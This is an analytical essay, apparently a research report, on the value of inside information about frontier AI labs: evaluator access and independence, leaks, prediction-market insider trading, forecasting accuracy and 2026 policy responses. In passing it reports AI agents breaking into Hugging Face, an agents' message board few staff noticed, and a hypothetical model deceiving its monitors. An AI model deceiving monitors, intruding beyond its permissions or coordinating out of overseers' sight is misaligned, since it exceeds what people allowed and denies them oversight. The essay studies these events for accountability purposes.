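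The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. Both brought forward their switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

On December 2 the National Security Agency had already urged the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" the same switch. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a briefing from the US, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, but saw no immediate threat.

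An ordinary reader can be confident that the weaknesses exist. The British agency got its information from the US government and did not find the weaknesses independently, but this matters less in mathematics than it would for a report of an event, because a competent cryptographer can check an argument whoever supplied it. The companies decided to change their own systems sooner, which suggests that they took the result seriously. Unreleased models had also clearly helped to produce a result important enough for governments to act on, which no test of a public model could have shown.

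Readers can't tell which algorithms are weak, how much easier an attack has become, how much of the work the models did without help, or whether the two labs found the same weakness. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance, which rules out one of the worst possibilities if the report is right. Bitcoin's price fell sharply anyway, although the statement didn't indicate whether the weaknesses affected Bitcoin.

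The assurance that there is no immediate threat is harder to assess than the existence of the flaws. Whether the assurance is right depends partly on how quickly someone else could rediscover the flaws, and the people best placed to judge that have reasons to avoid a panic. The most sensible response for a business is to follow the official advice and plan its move to post-quantum standards, which it would have needed to do eventually.

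This delay in disclosure was deliberate and probably justified. An attacker with the full method could use it before banks, hospitals and software companies had time to replace the weak algorithms. By contrast, a lab that finds its model has been deceiving its monitors can usually say so without helping anyone carry out an attack.

### The price of secrecy

Labs give three main reasons for confidentiality, some better than others. The cryptography case shows why some technical details are too dangerous to publish. Security is another good reason, because everyone who holds a lab's secrets is a possible target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models in March and spent a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake.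 METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but treated both incidents as near misses.

Redactions made to protect trade secrets are the hardest to judge. If faster AI development is dangerous, the public may be safer because Anthropic kept the evidence in METR's assessment from other developers. But the secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead, and outsiders cannot tell which motive was behind a particular redaction.

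Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show secrets to financial auditors, possible buyers and people they hire to test their security. But financial auditors and security testers have had longer to develop reliable methods. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "auditing" AI risk is premature because nobody has settled how to measure whether a model might escape human control. If the evidence stays private, other researchers can't criticize an evaluator's method or suggest a better one, and the public would depend on a few people's opinions, even if those people were honest.

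Evaluators also have to consider whether the lab will give them access again. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to be a real check, and emphasizes that the company can revoke its access. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees and that it shares a research center with some of them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. That comparison makes the evaluators sound more independent than they are, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisors.

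Dependence on the lab makes METR's reports much weaker evidence, but Gyges goes too far in concluding that METR can't be a meaningful check at all. Suppose readers think there is a 20 percent chance that a lab has a serious problem. Suppose also that an evaluator with full access would find any such problem. If the evaluator would report it nine times out of ten, a clean report lowers that chance to about 2 percent. If fear of losing access meant the evaluator would report it only six times out of ten, a clean report would still lower the chance to about 9 percent.

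Labs could reduce that fear by guaranteeing access for a fixed period and letting someone else decide whether to end it early. Money from a shared fund would also help, as Anthropic itself suggests. Neither change would require labs to disclose more confidential information.

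## What inside information is worth to a forecaster or policymaker

Some of the private information an evaluator learns inside a lab will be public in a few weeks, and some wouldn't change anyone's plans. In *How useful is the information you get*, a May 2026 post on the blog of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, Buck and Anders guess that a well-connected outsider would currently learn about as much from a job at a frontier lab as from seeing 2.5 months into the future.

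### The crystal ball

Buck, who drafted the post, imagines choosing between a crystal ball that shows him everything he would know a certain number of months from now and a job at a company like OpenAI or Anthropic, where he could see private information. The job is worth the number of months at which he would have no preference between the two. He counts only information that helps make AI go well, and leaves out other benefits, such as using the newest models for research.

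The 2.5 months is therefore not a typical delay. Employees know some things a week before the public, some ten months before, and some that the public will never learn. They also get inside information about only one lab, while the crystal ball covers them all. Labs keep some projects from their own staff, too. Buck still thinks that being a technical employee closes more than half the knowledge gap between an outside researcher like him and the company's chief executive.

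He considers safety practice the most valuable kind of inside knowledge. Employees know how a lab trains its models to behave, what goes wrong and how the lab fixes it. His main example is character training, which shapes a model's personality and values, and he thinks outsiders know very little about how frontier labs do it. One reader who replied to Buck and Anders disagreed, because OpenAI publishes a specification of how its models should behave and Anthropic has written about its models' characters. But outsiders can't learn from these documents exactly what a lab did to its latest model.

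Employees can also see how managers react to evidence that a model is misaligned, which is hard to judge from outside even though it isn't exactly secret. Some people Buck knows moderately changed their views on misalignment after seeing private information, while others said it made little difference.

Knowledge of what new models can do comes second. Staff can use a model before the lab announces it, but competition now pushes labs to release most models soon after they finish testing. Insiders also get surprised. ChatGPT's success surprised people who had worked on it, and DeepSeek's V3 model was better than most employees of American labs seem to have expected.

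Buck ranks algorithms and model designs last. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are not far behind the labs' private ones, so he doubts that the labs have many decisive secrets. He concedes that open-weight developers probably trained partly on the outputs of leading models, which makes the gap look smaller than it is. One exception was the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which describe how best to divide computing power between a larger model and more training data. OpenAI and Anthropic knew them before DeepMind published them, and that knowledge would have helped outsiders predict progress.

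One reader believed that labs had kept many trade secrets but couldn't reconcile this with how well open-weight models perform. The reader also pointed out that people inside a lab may work on an idea for years before anyone knows whether it will succeed. Many of these ideas fail, but an employee at least knows which ones the lab takes seriously.

All this rests on one person's judgment. Buck reports that the employees he asked gave a similar figure on average, but he doesn't say how many he asked, and he would like someone to do a proper survey. An estimate of one month or six months would also be hard to disprove. His estimate is still useful because he regularly exchanges views with insiders, and because others can dispute a definite number.

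The best score on Epoch AI's index of model abilities has recently risen by about 14 points a year, or about three points in 2.5 months. That is roughly the margin of error on Epoch's score for the leading model in September. For someone who only wants to know how capable the best models are, a 2.5-month advantage is therefore hard to distinguish from measurement error.

### Why most readers are further behind

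Buck is an unusually well-connected outsider. He talks to lab employees all the time, and some of them tell him things that sound like leaks. He also often hears gossip about one lab from friends at another. The 2.5 months is therefore the gap between a lab employee and an outsider with these contacts.

A person who reads only system cards and company blogs is behind both the employee and Buck. Nobody has estimated how far behind Buck they are, and the gap varies a lot by subject. Someone who followed the press in November 2023 had a rough idea that OpenAI was making progress in mathematical reasoning nearly ten months before it released o1, but the accidental leak about Mythos gave its readers a lead of less than two weeks.

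One advantage of reading only official channels is that the reader avoids false rumors. A forecaster who believed the rumor that DeepSeek would release R2 in May 2025 would have done better not to hear it. According to one reply to Buck's post, insiders have a similar weakness, because people who are sure that their own lab has the secret to some ability may ignore outside research on it.

### How far ahead the internal models are

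| Model | Beginning of the gap | End of the gap | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI finished pre-training | Release | About 7 months |
| o1 | Press reports on Q*, November 2023 | Release, September 2024 | 10 months |
| OpenAI's math olympiad model | Gold medal-level result, summer 2025 | Still unreleased in late August | Months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's staff began using it | Anthropic published test results, April 2026 | 1 month or more |
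| OpenAI's research prototype | Used in hacking tests by July 2026 | OpenAI never planned to release it | No end date |

The figures for GPT-4, o1 and Mythos are from Buck and Anders. The Mythos figure is probably a little low, since staff had the model for at least six weeks.

These gaps start at different points, so an average would mean little. GPT-4's seven months include the time OpenAI needed to turn a raw model into a usable product and test it. The ten months for o1 probably overstate the insiders' lead, since Q* was still at an early stage in November 2023. But employees at least knew that the method was promising.

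The public can know about a model that hasn't been released. AI Frontiers noted in August 2025 that OpenAI had just launched GPT-5 while holding back a model good enough for a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. OpenAI had announced that result itself, so anyone who read its announcements knew that its best math model was not available to customers.

Labs did the same in 2026. The Decoder reported in May that an internal OpenAI model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem about points in a plane. In December, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), another unreleased model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology. Labs have good reason to publicize such results, and other mathematicians can check the proofs without access to the model. But outsiders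 don't learn how many problems the model failed to solve, what the attempts cost, or how it behaves on other kinds of work.

Sometimes people miss what a lab has published. *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?*, an early 2025 newsletter article, reports that most big news sites ignored OpenAI's announcement of o3 on December 20, 2024. The next day, several leading newspapers and magazines ran headlines suggesting that AI progress was slowing. Someone who read OpenAI's website that weekend would have been better informed than someone who relied on the press, even allowing for o3's inflated math score.

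### Has the insiders' advantage grown?

Buck and Anders expected the advantage of having inside information to shrink at first, as competition forced labs to release models faster. They thought it would grow later if AI began to speed up one company's research so much that the company pulled ahead of the others. That company could then keep its best models for itself, and gossip might stop reaching outsiders just when they most needed it.

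Part of this had happened by December 2026. Anthropic estimated in September that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Both Anthropic and OpenAI had stronger models than the ones they sold, and many of their employees doubted that the companies could release them safely.

But no company had pulled so far ahead that it could stop releasing models. Between September 1 and mid-November, Anthropic and OpenAI released Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The labs held back other models mainly because those models seemed dangerous, which isn't the reason Buck and Anders emphasized. Gossip also continued, and more than two dozen people spoke to Axios in November.

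Outsiders also gained some sources that hardly existed in the spring, including OpenAI's incident page and METR's reports from inside Anthropic. Since May, the insiders' lead has probably grown on capabilities but may have narrowed a little on safety practice. Nobody has repeated the estimate, so this is a guess too.

METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. If so, someone who is still 2.5 months behind has missed as much progress as someone who was five months behind at the earlier pace.

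The summer's incidents also showed a limit to the value of working at a lab. For anyone worried about runaway agents on June 1, 2026, seeing 2.5 months ahead would have been far more useful than an ordinary job at OpenAI. It would have revealed the attack on Hugging Face and OpenAI's August talk about the agents' message board. An ordinary OpenAI employee didn't know about the attack, which hadn't happened yet, or the message board, which only one team had noticed.

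### Do insiders make better forecasts?

If inside information is valuable, people who have it should predict AI progress better than people who don't. The available studies don't test this directly, because none scores lab employees' forecasts separately.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP), by Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), describes a monthly survey that offers the closest evidence on whether inside information improves forecasts. Its 339 experts include computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people from industry, some of them technical staff at frontier labs. Differences between these groups' forecasts were small and rarely statistically significant. This is consistent with inside information adding little to long-range forecasts, but lab staff were only part of the industry group, and some may have been reluctant to reveal confidential knowledge through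 their answers.

The leaders of the labs did expect faster progress than the average expert. They had predicted AI at or above human level by dates between 2026 and 2029. The average expert gave a 23 percent chance to the "rapid" scenario for 2030, which was the closest to those predictions, and a 28 percent chance to a scenario in which progress nearly stopped.

The forecasts for one of the survey's questions already look much too low. In August and September 2025, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are famous open problems in mathematics. The experts, 57 of whom worked in industry, gave a 10 percent chance by 2027 and 20 percent by 2030. The public and superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events, gave similar answers.

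About a year later OpenAI published a solution to one of these problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The best clue was a public prediction from January 2025, when the head of Google DeepMind said that his company, working with mathematicians, would solve a Millennium problem in 12 to 18 months. It later emerged that he meant Navier–Stokes. Many of the more optimistic forecasters cited his prediction, according to LEAP. The pessimists mostly ignored it or dismissed corporate statements in general, and one cited the president of the institute that offers the prizes, who thought AI was very far from saying anything serious about the problems.

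In this case the company's boast was a better guide than the independent authority, even though a different company reached the goal first and it took 20 months. Some of the low forecasts had another cause in the prize rules, which require at least two years between publication and an award. Some forecasters thought this made the earlier dates almost impossible, whatever AI could do.

Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) is a stricter version of the question. In June 2026 the median forecast, from only 17 people, was December 2035. The AI must work without human help and a peer-reviewed journal must publish the proof, so the results of the fall may not settle the question. Still, few people who had seen the labs' internal models that June would have picked 2035.

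The experts' forecast for math tests was also too low. They expected AI to score 75 percent on the three easier tiers of FrontierMath by 2030. By September 2026, two models older than Astra had scored 83 percent on the hardest tier, according to OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, both groups had raised their expectations of AI's impact by the spring.

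Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that a reader could have done well by taking what the leaders expected within six months and assuming it would take six to 18 months.

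This is the best evidence that people inside the labs knew something, but it's weaker than it looks. Company leaders always have a commercial reason to predict rapid progress, so they will seem well informed whenever progress is rapid. A single 18-month period is too short to tell whether they had knowledge or were habitually optimistic. They also made their predictions in public, so anyone could use them without inside access.

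Familiarity with the field probably helps. In a tournament that began in 2022, specialists assigned probabilities of 21, 25 and 44 percent to the outcomes that occurred on three AI tests, while superforecasters assigned 9, 7 and 20 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. But these specialists were not lab insiders, and they too underestimated the results.

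Outsiders can forecast very well when the relevant numbers are public. Epoch AI examined a survey in which 421 people, recruited mainly through social media and a newsletter, predicted AI progress in 2025.

| Question | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
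| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Forecasters did worst on revenue, which the labs kept largely private. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Someone who knew the correct figure and assumed that revenue would triple, as the more optimistic forecasters did, would have predicted $19.2 billion. Access to the labs' private accounts would therefore have closed less than a quarter of the gap between forecast and actual revenue. The rest came from growth that hardly anyone expected.

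Readers can be too suspicious of official channels as well as too trusting. On the hacking question, many forecasters thought that labs would hesitate to publish high test scores because regulators might notice, but the labs published them.

### Bets on release dates

Prediction markets put a price on inside information. On sites such as Polymarket, people buy contracts that pay out if an event happens by a certain date. AI model releases are a popular subject.

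The Information reported that a handful of accounts bet in early December 2025 that OpenAI would release a new model by December 13. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, and four of the accounts made more than $13,000 between them. Their owners may have been employees, friends of employees or lucky guessers.

The evidence that at least one insider traded is firmer. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes WIRED's report that OpenAI had dismissed someone who "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets". OpenAI did not disclose the employee's name or the bets. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* describes 77 suspicious positions held by 60 accounts, including bets on when OpenAI would release GPT-5 and its video generator, Sora. Suspicious timing doesn't prove that these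 accounts used inside information, and the dismissed employee may have had nothing to do with these bets.

In May 2026, prosecutors charged a Google software engineer who had allegedly looked up confidential company data, bet about $2.75 million on related markets and made about $1.2 million in seven weeks, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*. It is the largest known insider trading case at an AI company, though it did not involve AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that he had bet on search trends. These are allegations, but they show how much a confidential number can be worth when enough people will take the other side of the bet.

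A forecaster might be able to learn secrets from market prices. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Information Leakage at Population Scale*, tried to measure how much of a market's total price movement happens before the news is public. If a contract opens at 40 cents, reaches 70 just before the announcement and then pays a dollar, half the movement came before the news. A high share could mean that informed people were buying.

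The method gave a usable score for only 88 of the study's 12,708 markets on government decisions, military action and company news, and only 12 of those scores held up when Nechepurenko slightly changed the assumed time of the news. One difficulty is that a contract with a deadline loses value each day that nothing happens, so an insider's purchases may only slow the fall in its price, and an observer would see nothing unusual.

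Nechepurenko cites a study that looked at accounts instead of prices. Using Polymarket's complete records, it found that about 3 percent of accounts were responsible for most of the movement toward correct prices, and it flagged 1,950 of 1.72 million accounts as possible insiders. None of this work is specifically about AI releases, so nobody knows how much can be learned from prices in those markets. At best, a forecaster could have used them to anticipate GPT-5.2 a few days early, which would help a competitor plan its own launch but hardly matters to a legislator.

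### When a leak is worth acting on

Information is valuable to a policymaker only if it might change a decision. Suppose a regulator can audit a lab at a cost of 1. If the lab has a hidden problem, the audit will find it and prevent a loss of 10. The regulator thinks the probability of a problem is 0.05, so the expected loss without an audit is 0.5. That is less than the audit costs, so the regulator does not audit the lab.

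Suppose the regulator can also see leaks. As in the earlier example, a leak appears with probability 0.3 if there is a problem and 0.05 if there isn't.

1. The probability of a leak is 0.05 × 0.3 + 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.0625.
2. A leak raises the probability of a problem to 0.015 ÷ 0.0625, or 0.24.
3. The expected loss is then 2.4, so an audit saves 1.4 on average.
4. Without a leak, the probability falls to about 0.04 and the regulator still does nothing.

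Access to leaks is therefore worth 0.0625 × 1.4, or about 0.09 units. If one unit is $1 million, the regulator should be willing to pay up to about $90,000 to learn of any leak about this lab.

The same calculation applies to the lab's own safety report. In the earlier example, a lab published an unfavorable report with probability 0.4 if its model was unsafe and 0.05 if the model was safe.

| What the regulator can see | Average cost, including audits | Saving |
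|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | None |
| Leaks | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| The lab's reports | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Both, if they are independent | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| The truth | 0.05 | 0.45 |

With these invented numbers, official reports are worth more than leaks. For a regulator who already reads the reports, leaks add only about 0.04. Even with both sources, the regulator gets less than half the value of perfect knowledge, which is a reason to pay for inside access or independent tests.

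Leaks are useful here only when the regulator is fairly close to changing its mind. If the starting probability were 0.2, the regulator would audit with or without a leak. If it were 0.01, a leak would raise it only to about 0.06, and the regulator would still do nothing. With these numbers, whether there is a leak affects the decision only for starting probabilities between about 0.02 and 0.13.

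If the possible loss were 100, an audit would be worthwhile at a probability of 0.05 even without a leak. So for catastrophic risks, a regulator that can run cheap audits should run them routinely rather than wait for a leak. A leak could still help auditors decide where to look.

A forecaster gains less than the regulator does from the same leaks. With the leaks, someone repeatedly predicting whether labs have hidden problems would improve their average Brier score by about 5 percent, from 0.0475 to 0.0451. Most of the time no leak appears, and the forecast hardly changes.

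### How disclosures moved policy in 2026

The strongest government response so far came after the labs' own admissions. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, over their agents' break-ins. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026), the Commission had reportedly asked both companies by mid-October how they contain and test their models.

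The Commission could do this because, since August 2, it has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Some lawyers argue that an exemption for research protects the companies. If they are right, the law may not cover the tests in which agents did the most damage.

Investigations like these could also discourage candor. A lab that searches its old records and reports what it finds gives regulators a reason to investigate, so labs may choose not to look. Regulators could reduce this problem by treating prompt disclosure leniently and punishing labs that fail to monitor their agents.

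But OpenAI made its first admission only after Hugging Face announced that it had been broken into, so Hugging Face deserves some of the credit for what followed. Press investigations also directly influenced OpenAI, which promised regular incident reports after Reuters exposed OpenAI agents' use of the German wiki.

In October, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates objected that it was weaker than the main bill already before Congress and would override some state laws. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The leak had this effect because it came while the text could still change, and because readers could judge the document without trusting the person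 who leaked it.

The fastest response followed a private disclosure. The National Security Agency warned about cryptography three days before the labs made their public statement. By contrast, it is hard to identify a law or an investigation that resulted from any of the year's resignations. The resignations may have changed legislators' general attitude, but that would be difficult to trace.

Early knowledge matters much more for an emergency than for legislation. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm their models accidentally cause to third parties. Most of its measures wouldn't start for 18 months. At the current rate, Epoch's index would rise by 21 points in that time, slightly more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The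 people drafting such a law need to plan for models that don't exist yet, so learning about today's internal models 2.5 months sooner would hardly help them.

### Four dates

The table shows what someone who read only the labs' own publications would have missed on four dates. Each delay runs from the day other outsiders could first learn of the matter to the day the lab responsible published its own account. Statements to reporters don't count as publications.

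| Date | What the reader would have missed | Where others learned of it | The lab's own account | Missed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1, 2024 | OpenAI was making unusual progress in mathematical reasoning | Reuters, November 22, 2023 | Release of o1, September 12, 2024 | Nearly 10 months |
| April 1, 2026 | Anthropic had a powerful new model called Mythos | Accidental leak, March 26 | System card, April 7 | 12 days |
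| July 18, 2026 | An AI agent system had broken into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, July 16 | OpenAI's post, July 21 | 5 days |
| December 5, 2026 | Labs and researchers were reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents | Axios, September 26 | None known that confirms the number | At least 10 weeks |
| December 5, 2026 | Many lab employees doubted that their strongest models were safe to release | Axios, November 24 | None known | At least 11 days |
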